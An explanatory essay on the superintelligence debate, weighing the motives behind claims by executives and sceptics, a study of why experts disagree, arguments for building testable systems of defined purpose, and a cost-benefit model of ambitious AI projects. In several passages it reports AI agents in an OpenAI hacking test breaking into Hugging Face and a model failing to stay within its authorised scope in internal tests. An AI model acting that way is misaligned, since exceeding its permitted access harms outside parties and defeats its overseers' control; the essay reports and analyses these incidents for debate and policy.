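Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. But a person's motive for making a claim can matter when the only evidence for the claim is that they made it. Suppose 100 start-ups are looking for investors, and 20 of them have a product that will work. All 100 founders say theirs will work, because a founder who said anything else would get no money. After an investor hears one founder say this, that founder's product still has only a 20% chance of working.

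Suppose that 20 of the 80 founders whose products won't work admit it. Only 80 founders still claim that their products will work, 20 of them truthfully, so the chance that such a claim is true rises to 25%. The weight of a statement therefore depends on how much more likely the speaker is to make it if it is true than if it is false. In the first case, founders were equally likely to make the claim either way. A founder's admission that the product doesn't work gives the investor much better information, because founders with working products have no reason to say that.

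By this standard, Altman's announcement that humanity has entered the singularity is very weak evidence that it has, because he would have had much the same reasons to make it if progress had been slower. But the investor in the example has no reason to lower her estimate below 20% merely because founders always praise their products. Similarly, an executive's commercial motives can be a reason to ignore a statement, but not to treat it as evidence that superintelligence is impossible.

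One partial exception is that a founder who only talks is less likely to have a working product, if every founder who had one would demonstrate it. Musk gave no demonstration when he declared in November that superintelligence had arrived, which is some evidence against his claim. Anthropic, by contrast, let outsiders check its proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The company profits from the result, but its motives don't affect whether each step passes a computer check.

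### Statements that cost the speaker something

The commercial explanation is easiest to test where people have said or done things that seemed to work against their interests. The oldest predictions come closest to lacking a commercial motive, since the people who made them had no AI company to promote. Vinge's 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes an argument Good made in the 1960s, when there was no AI industry like today's. Turing's lecture was even earlier. So nobody invented the idea to sell language models, although companies may have adopted it for that purpose.

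Good had no commercial motive, but he was still wrong to predict that people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Geraci's work suggests that early researchers had their own interest in making bold predictions, which could bring grants and public attention.

Employees of AI companies have more to lose, because they often hold shares in those companies and slower AI development could reduce their wealth. A group of them nonetheless asked for a slower pace in a letter in July 2026. Signing a letter is a fairly low-risk way to object, however, especially alongside others. Who would have to slow down also matters, since a limit on the whole industry might protect the companies already in the lead.

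Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so he gave up shares he would have received by staying. According to Prospect, he also wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over.

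Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he was sincere. He had worked at two leading laboratories, so he was well placed to know what his colleagues believed. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, supported his comments and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade above 10%. This counts against the simplest commercial explanation, that insiders spread a story they don't believe.

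Ball finds it strange that a junior researcher set off such a large public debate, and he complains that journalists assumed the people who build the technology must know best. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, is more senior, and he called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". But even when an expert gives up a fortune, this is better evidence that he is sincere than that he is right. Gebru and Torres would expect sincere belief, because they attribute the race to ideology as well as greed.

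Ball suggests that technology leaders have promoted the myth of their own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it, which may be true of some of them. But if the commercial explanation covers sincere belief as well as salesmanship, neither a boast nor a resignation would be evidence against it, so it becomes very hard to test.

Companies have also made commercial sacrifices. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to hold back a finished product. But fear of lawsuits after the Hugging Face break-in could also explain the decision, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI put safety before profit. It also doesn't show that the model was close to superintelligence, because a system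 can be unreliable without being especially intelligent.

The financial incentives on the other side are very large. When O'Sullivan wrote his essay, OpenAI was valued at an estimated $500 billion. By the end of September 2026, according to a Bloomberg report, the company was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public. At that valuation, a statement that raised the company's value by 1% would be worth $14 billion to its owners.

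Much of that value may come from ordinary sales. O'Sullivan wrote that AI companies had yet to show a consistent path to supporting themselves, but in August The Business Times reported that OpenAI's annual revenue had passed $40 billion. An investor could reasonably buy shares in such a company without expecting superintelligence. But the valuation was about 35 times that revenue, so it depended heavily on future growth. Statements about future capabilities made while a company is selling shares deserve the most skepticism.

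### Applying the same test to the sceptics

Sceptics have interests too. LeCun left Meta to found a company that develops world models. His claim that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence would appeal to investors in such a company, whether or not it is true. By the standard applied to Altman, LeCun's word should therefore count for little. His interests do not make his arguments any weaker, and researchers can test those arguments by giving models unfamiliar environments.

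Other sceptics have less money at stake but still have reputations to protect, and would find it embarrassing to change sides. Marcus has doubted large language models for years and has a public bet on the outcome. Marx hosts a podcast called *Tech Won't Save Us*. Gebru told Truthdig that the movements she criticises are "actually preventing me from doing my job". Brennan would find it just as embarrassing to change sides, having defended those movements in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism.

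Social pressure can also work against belief in superintelligence. One academic told Field and colleagues that peers ridicule the idea. Where this happens, some researchers may keep quiet about a prospect they take seriously, just as some employees of AI companies may keep quiet about their doubts.

It is reasonable to discount executives' statements more heavily than critics', because a successful laboratory can make its founders billionaires, while a critic may sell some books. The most useful remarks are again those that go against the speaker's side. Dettmers argues that AGI will not happen, yet he is enthusiastic about AI agents. Torres spent years among longtermists before rejecting their views. Brennan defends the movements but agrees that many of their members don't notice their own assumptions.

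### What the two sides give as their reasons

Arguments about motive would matter most if the two sides had few substantive reasons for their views, or if they wanted different things. To study the reasons people give, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to reconstruct each guest's arguments about the risks of AI in the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast. The podcast is a series of long interviews that includes many AI researchers and executives. Two models worked separately, and a third compared their answers and decided on a final version.

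Koçak and colleagues sorted the premises of each argument into five types: current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, values and definitions. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones by different speakers. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. For these pairs, the researchers used the models to look for *root* disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

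| Type of premise | Expected share of root disagreements | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.1% |

The expected share is how often people used each type of premise, so the two columns would match if speakers had been equally likely to disagree about every premise. They disagreed about forecasts more than twice as often as expected and about current facts half as often as expected. Causes and forecasts together accounted for about two thirds of the root disagreements, and values for one ninth.

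LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they make different predictions about AI. LeCun expects capabilities to grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks that many good AI systems could contain the damage from a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and argues that a single failure could leave no chance to correct it. More evidence about the speed of progress could in principle narrow their disagreement.

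This supports Brennan's view that the dispute is mostly about what is true and what will happen. It doesn't refute explanations based on religion, ideology or money, because people whose beliefs came from any of these would still defend them with claims about cause and effect. Koçak and colleagues say they study stated reasoning, which may differ from private reasoning. People also often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer 42.5% of the premises about values from the rest of the argument.

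The podcast's host chooses his guests, so the sample may leave out much of the opposition. People who care most about the present harms of AI might disagree with the field's leaders about values far more often than LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree with each other about them. The method did fairly well when two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments. They found nothing invented, and 196 of the arguments drew no objection from either reviewer. Koçak and colleagues also cite an earlier project in which opposing experts argued for months. It reached the same conclusion about causes and forecasts, but the experts ended up little closer to agreement.

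Koçak and colleagues warn that these disagreements could become conflicts of identity, which new evidence would no longer settle. Accusations about motive could speed this up if people come to judge a claim about AI mainly by which side it helps.

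## The argument for building what is feasible

Many people who think superintelligence is a fantasy, and many who think it could kill everyone, give engineers the same advice, which is to build systems with defined and attainable purposes. There are four separate arguments for this: engineers can test such systems properly, AGI is too vague a goal to guide research, AI creates value only when people use it, and attention to superintelligence distracts from present problems. All four could be right even if superintelligence is possible.

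### Systems that engineers can test

Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build AGI to eugenics, but they base their practical advice on an engineering argument. They argue that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, but that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. They urge researchers to work on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols".

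Suppose a company sells a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays of adults. Its engineers can collect 3,000 scans from the hospitals that will use it. If the program classifies every scan correctly, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000, because a program with a higher rate would have had at least a 95% chance of getting at least one wrong.

The calculation works only if the test scans resemble the ones the program will later analyze. No one can assemble such a sample for a system meant to do any task, since nobody knows what people will ask of it. Jaiswal quotes the paper as calling current models "unscoped and thus unsafe". The paper adds that developers who train on enormous datasets are less likely to document or understand what the data contain.

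A defined task doesn't guarantee a good product, as the failure of the hospital sepsis program showed. But outside researchers could measure that failure because everyone agreed on what the program was supposed to detect.

A better objection is that people use many general-purpose tools that nobody has tested for every purpose. The maker of an electric motor tests the motor, and a company that puts it into a lift tests the lift. A hospital could likewise test a general language model on one job, such as summarising letters between doctors, and forbid every other use.

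This approach fails when a system can do things nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI's models had a defined task, a scored hacking test, but they still broke into Hugging Face. A lift motor can't do anything comparable. The testing argument is therefore stronger against systems with wide powers to act than against systems that merely know about many subjects.

### A goal too vague to guide research

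Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to the goal itself. They deliberately leave AGI undefined because they are writing about the disagreement over its definition. They describe six "traps" that make it hard for researchers to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

One trap is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word for different goals. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Journalists reported in December 2024 that under its agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company might meet either definition without meeting the other. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart had already classified definitions of AGI in *Unsocial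 Intelligence* and found that they rest on incompatible values and assumptions.

Vague goals also lead to bad science. In confirmatory research, a scientist states a hypothesis in advance and tries to refute it. In exploratory research, she looks for patterns without knowing what she will find. Both are legitimate, but a researcher who presents exploratory results as confirmation can never be proved wrong. If nobody has said what would count as progress towards AGI, almost any good test score can be called progress afterwards.

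"Generality debt" is the trap closest to the testing argument. Programmers take on technical debt when they use a shortcut that makes more work for them later. A developer who calls a system general similarly puts off deciding what it is for and who should decide. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count at least eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, which can refer, for example, to the number of tasks a system performs or to its performance on data unlike its training data.

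The remaining traps concern who chooses the goals, and why. Researchers may present a value judgement as neutral mathematics, and the paper gives Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as an example. That criticism is fair, since their measure depends on a human choice about which environments are simple. Researchers may also adopt a goal because of money or luck, or leave out the people the technology will affect.

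The paper recommends pursuing many specific goals and having a wider range of people set them. It concedes that researchers could ease several of the problems by defining AGI better instead of giving it up. But people usually adopt AGI as a goal because they want one vision to unify the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and the word attracts hype however carefully a researcher defines it.

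The definition of superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI* partly answers the objection that the goal is vague, because a reader can say which systems would fail to meet it. If the field must have a single overarching goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", but that is at least as vague as AGI. They can reply that there are established ways to find out whether a technology meets the needs of a particular group, such as patients.

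One of the paper's historical examples shows the risk of funding only what looks feasible. For decades most of the field neglected neural networks, while industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs that applied handwritten rules to a narrow job such as diagnosing an infection. A funder in the 1980s who wanted defined, attainable goals would have chosen expert systems. Funding many goals, as the paper recommends, would have kept some money in neural networks. The same reasoning supports devoting a smaller share of compute to AGI today, but it is no reason to devote none.

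In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he too thought the term was of little use, as Goldman (2025) reported in an article about Silicon Valley's turn to pragmatism. His statements did not stay pragmatic, and eleven months later he was announcing the singularity.

### Value comes from use

Dettmers ends his essay against AGI with an economic argument. AI is valuable because it makes people more productive, and he thinks adoption limits this more than capability does. A slightly better model or more software adds little where the existing ones are good enough. He predicts that organisations whose main goal is superintelligence will lose to those that spread AI through the economy.

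In a January 2026 post, he also describes building an AI system to handle his email. It improved daily until the gains levelled off. He then timed himself with it and with ordinary Gmail, and Gmail was faster. Most of the time went on reading and correcting, and the AI had only changed what he had to read.

Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, and Selina Xu, who works on AI policy in his office, made a similar case in the New York Times in August 2025. New Savanna's *NYTimes on AI* (2025) quotes their article at length. Schmidt and Xu worried that Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI was alienating the public and wasting existing technology. They wrote that Chinese companies were putting AI into hospitals, electric cars and household appliances, and that villages were holding competitions to improve AI tools for the harvest. They thought careful use of existing models could already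 deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI.

Schmidt favours application, but he does not dismiss superintelligence as impossible. Five months earlier he had written *Superintelligence Strategy* with Alexandr Wang, who had not yet joined Meta, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. They warned that a government crash programme to build AGI could backfire, and proposed deterrence and international cooperation to keep superhuman AI from getting out of control, according to Fortune (2025).

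A week after the op-ed, China made applying AI official policy. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) set a target of more than 70% "penetration" for smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) lists science, industry and public services among the six priority areas. But the United States Studies Centre in Sydney points out that the government did not say how to measure penetration. If owning a phone with an AI assistant counts, China could meet the target without much changing how people work.

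Many people contrast a practical Chinese approach to AI with a speculative American one, and they are partly right. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, contrasts China's focus on particular industries with the billions that the United States is putting into superintelligence. But in March 2026, China's new five-year plan called for exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

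The mention of AGI in China's five-year plan may mean less than it seems to. According to *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, the Chinese phrase can also refer to general-purpose AI, without implying that it matches or surpasses people, and it takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* finds that the plan puts broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. China is pursuing both, with most of the emphasis on deployment.

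How much AI achieves depends on both what it can do and how widely people use it. Suppose that 22% of firms use AI, the latest American figure, and that it does a tenth of the work in each. If all firms are of similar size, AI does 2.2% of all the work. Doubling either the number of firms using AI or the share of work it does in each would bring this to 4.4%, so the better investment is whichever costs less. With so much money already going into data centres, that could well be helping more firms to use present models.

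But money and people don't move freely between building better models and applying existing ones. A chip designer can't easily reorganise a hospital, and investors who pay for data centres in the hope of superintelligence might not pay for staff training instead. Schmidt and Xu also write that uses should advance "as the frontier advances", and the tools they want people to use came largely from companies trying to build AGI. Their case for more work on applications is strong, but it doesn't show that anyone should stop working on better models.

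### What talk of superintelligence displaces

In 2023 discussion of superintelligence reached the White House and the UN Security Council. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, O'Shaughnessy (2023) suggested that political leaders ask whether the subject was diverting resources from known problems, whether it was being used to justify expensive policies, and whether it was shutting people out of the debate.

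His best evidence for diversion came from the voluntary commitments that AI companies had just made to the White House. These applied only to models more powerful than any that then existed, so they largely left out the products the companies were already selling. Altman had likewise told Congress that his proposed licences were not for what current models could do. O'Shaughnessy also feared that licences would hurt small companies, and that belief in an imminent superintelligence could lead America to adopt riskier restrictions on trade with China. He noted that when governments treat AI as a matter of national security, they discuss it in meetings that civil rights groups don't attend.

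Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, gives a different form of the argument in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He wrote it in 2026, the day after Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill billions of people. He thinks the large laboratories have no idea how to build a superintelligence, but that the attempt causes harm because people who believe the fate of humanity depends on a race care less about the damage they do on the way. He blames this belief for the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI, he writes, took a common kind of AI agent, removed its restrictions and released many copies into a poorly isolated environment to do well on a hacking test. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental cars onto a motorway in the hope that one of them wins a navigation contest.

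Newport acknowledges that OpenAI's plans to sell shares may have been another motive. A reader objected that laboratories have to run such tests, because rivals and hostile states will use agents in this way whatever OpenAI does. That is a reason to run the tests, but it hardly justifies running them in a poorly secured environment. Newport's case for caution is much better supported than his technical judgement that superintelligence is many innovations away, and doesn't depend on it.

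An opinion article on the South African site ITWeb is closer to O'Shaughnessy's version. It argues that an agenda built around superintelligence could divert attention from insecure products, surveillance, concentrated power, and data centres' use of water and electricity. It adds that saying an AI has "gone rogue" hides who gave the system its permissions.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from the present harms of AI. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they report three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, others read about present harms such as bias or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing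 a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms, which still worried them more.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence against the claim that frightening headlines make the public forget about bias or lost jobs. It has little bearing on O'Shaughnessy's worry, because a legislature has limited time and must choose among issues that voters can worry about all at once. To test his claim, someone would have to compare what governments and funders did before and after superintelligence became a popular subject.

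The two sets of problems also overlap more than they did in 2023. The Hugging Face break-in was a present harm, and it came from a test of the most advanced models. ITWeb recommends independent testing, mandatory incident reports and clear authority to halt a launch. Someone who expects superintelligence next year would want all of these too.

### AlphaFold, language models and the bitter lesson

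AlphaFold is the best example of why systems with a defined purpose are worth building. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years, but AlphaFold predicts it from the sequence of amino acids. It first looks up similar proteins in other species, because two positions that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network then uses these clues to predict the three-dimensional structure.

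Everyone could agree on whether AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, worked. Since 1994, teams in a contest held every two years have predicted protein shapes from their sequences, and the organisers have compared the predictions with laboratory measurements that had not yet been published. In 2020 AlphaFold's median score was about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of the measurements and a result no general-purpose AI of the time could have matched. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

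However, AlphaFold is a better example of a defined project than of a feasible one. Biologists had worked on the problem for about fifty years, and progress in the hardest part of the contest had been slow for a decade before DeepMind entered, so a cautious funder in 2016 might have rejected it. Engineers with a precise goal can recognise success without knowing beforehand whether they can achieve it.

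The best evidence against this argument comes from language. Until about 2018, a company that wanted to translate documents, sort customer reviews and pick out names in contracts usually needed a separate program for each job, with its own hand-labelled examples. General language models have displaced many of these programs. In 2023 Bloomberg announced a language model trained largely on financial documents. Within months, researchers found that GPT-4, which OpenAI had not built for finance, outperformed it on several financial tests. In a 2024 translation contest, the general model Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the top systems for most of the 11 language pairs.

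Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, described this pattern in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress levels off. Methods that rely on search and learning keep improving as computers get cheaper, and eventually overtake these programs. Deep search beat chess programs that imitated how grandmasters think, and statistical methods beat speech recognition programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers had put their expertise into the methods that lost.

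Sutton's essay is about methods, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to build general systems. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from games against itself, as Sutton would recommend, and it can only play Go. AlphaFold also fits the lesson fairly well. The 2020 version had a good deal of geometry built in, while its 2024 successor dropped some of this and also handles DNA, RNA and drug molecules. An engineer can therefore take Sutton's advice and still build for a single purpose. The projects at risk are those that spend years hand-coding knowledge for a job that a general model will soon do. The lesson also assumes that computing keeps getting cheaper, so it would be somewhat weaker if Dettmers is right about hardware.

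The line between special and general systems is less sharp than either side suggests. Newport writes that AI for proteins, games and driving has "very little to do with LLMs". AlphaFold does a very different job from a language model, but its network relies on attention, the mechanism that researchers developed for machine translation and that now underlies language models. The specialised coding model that Dettmers helped to build also learned from a larger general one. Producing 7,000 training examples for it took 19 GPU-days, so specialising a model may take little compute once somebody has built the general one.

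Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has argued that society could have superhuman abilities without a single general superintelligence. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he proposed "comprehensive AI services", each of which does a bounded job with a fixed amount of time and compute. For a new bridge, one service might propose designs, another calculate the loads and another estimate the cost, and people would then choose a design. Developing new services would also be a service, so AI could speed up AI research without any one system rewriting itself.

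If the services together could do everything, they might count as superintelligence under the definition in *From AGI to ASI*, which includes collectives. Drexler's proposal would then make the choice between feasible systems and superintelligence a question of how to organise the work. Engineers would reach superhuman ability gradually, by building one testable service after another.

The main doubt is whether customers would want to buy AI as a set of narrow services. Using one capable assistant is easier than coordinating fifty narrow ones, and developers have so far mostly sold single models that translate, write programs and summarise. But they also run many copies of those models on separate, limited jobs, which is closer to Drexler's picture than to a single mind. His scheme also needs someone to check that the services stay within their limits when they work together, which testing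 each one alone would not establish.

### Judging what is feasible

Advice to work on the feasible is useful only if people can tell what is feasible. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of scientists that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in The Times and soon afterwards thought of the chain reaction, in which each split atom sets off others. In December 1942, nine years after the speech, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor.

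Rutherford knew as much about the nucleus as anyone, and he was right that firing particles at atoms uses far more energy than it releases, because most of the particles miss. He was wrong to conclude that no other method would work. Similarly, a critic who shows that language models can't reach superintelligence has ruled out one method. To conclude that nobody will build superintelligence soon, the critic also has to rule out methods that nobody has thought of yet.

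Famous mistakes are a biased sample, though, since few people retell the story of an expert who correctly called something impossible. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences stopped examining designs for perpetual motion machines, which saved its members a lot of time. The Academy was right, even though physicists didn't establish the conservation of energy until decades later, so experts can be right about impossibility without a proof. But no one has built a perpetual motion machine since, while AI systems have done several tasks within a few years of critics judging them out of reach.

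Ambitious projects may also be worthwhile even if they fail, because of what people discover on the way. DeepMind's founders set out to build general intelligence, and their company produced AlphaFold. But modest projects have by-products too, and some of these made the ambitious projects possible. The attention mechanism came from work on translation, and the GPUs that train today's models descend from chips for video games.

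A small chance of superintelligence can also justify preparing for it. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) answers a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. Its title refers to the principle that the larger a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units, and spending 2 units on preparation would halve the loss. The preparation is worthwhile because it reduces the expected loss by 5 units, from 10 to 5.

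This argument supports work on safety, such as better tests and security, just as the risk of fire is a reason to buy insurance. It does not support building a superintelligence. It also depends on having some evidence for the 1% figure, because people could justify any expense if they were free to choose the probability and the loss.

### A choice with numbers

A funder's choice between a feasible project and an ambitious one can depend heavily on the ambitious project's chance of success. Suppose the feasible project returns 1.2 for every unit spent. The ambitious project returns 50 with probability *p*, and produces by-products worth 0.5 whether or not it succeeds. The ambitious project's expected return is therefore 50*p* + 0.5.

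| Chance of success | Feasible project | Ambitious project, if success is worth 50 | Ambitious project, if success costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2% | 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 5.5 | −4.5 |

If the chance of building a superintelligence is 1%, the feasible project is better, and if it is 2%, the ambitious one is. The two are equal at 1.4%. Nobody can estimate the chance that precisely, because forecasters with good records disagree by decades about when its precursors will arrive. Two sensible funders could therefore choose differently without either making a mistake in reasoning.

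The required chance of success also depends on the other numbers. If the by-products were worth nothing, the ambitious project would need a 2.4% chance of success to match the feasible one. If the by-products kept their value but success were worth 500 instead of 50, the project would need only a 0.14% chance. This is why people who imagine an enormous benefit can be unmoved by evidence that success is unlikely.

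A funder who backs many unlikely projects can also accept more risk than one who backs a single project. With 50 independent projects that each have a 2% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 64%. But attempts at superintelligence are not independent. Most of the leading laboratories use similar networks and training methods, so if those methods can't produce superintelligence, all of those laboratories will fail. To reduce that risk, a funder would have to back different methods, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend.

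In the last column of the table, success would do harm, so a higher chance of success makes the project worse, and evidence that superintelligence is close strengthens the case against trying. This can be true even when harm is unlikely. Suppose success has a 90% chance of being worth 50 and a 10% chance of costing 500. Its average value is 45 − 50 = −5, so the project is a bad investment at every value of *p*.

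A disagreement about whether to aim at superintelligence may therefore have little to do with feasibility. Two people can agree that *p* is 10% and draw opposite conclusions, because one expects a cure for most diseases and the other expects a catastrophe. The calculation also leaves out who gains and who loses. A laboratory might collect most of the 50 while the public bore most of the 500, so a project could be a good investment for the laboratory even though it was bad for everybody else.

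### Prohibiting what may be impossible

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

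The statement begins by praising what AI tools could do for health and prosperity, so its practical advice resembles that of Gebru and Torres or Dettmers. Its reasoning is almost the opposite of theirs. Nobody needs to prohibit something impossible, such as a perpetual motion machine, so a call to prohibit superintelligence presupposes that somebody might build one. It doesn't presuppose that this is likely, because even a 1% chance would justify a prohibition if the loss were large enough.

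Newport supports restrictions without believing that superintelligence is feasible. He wants governments to intervene because he thinks the attempts to build it do damage in themselves. But he and the signatories would need different laws. A ban on superintelligence would not have stopped the test that ended at Hugging Face, since OpenAI's agents were far from superintelligent. Rules about how laboratories contain their experiments might have, and they would apply whether or not the experiments could ever lead to superintelligence.

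New evidence also affects the two positions differently. Someone who favours modest systems because they think superintelligence is out of reach should become less sure of that advice each time a model does something the critics thought it couldn't. For Hinton or Bengio, the same result makes the prohibition more urgent.
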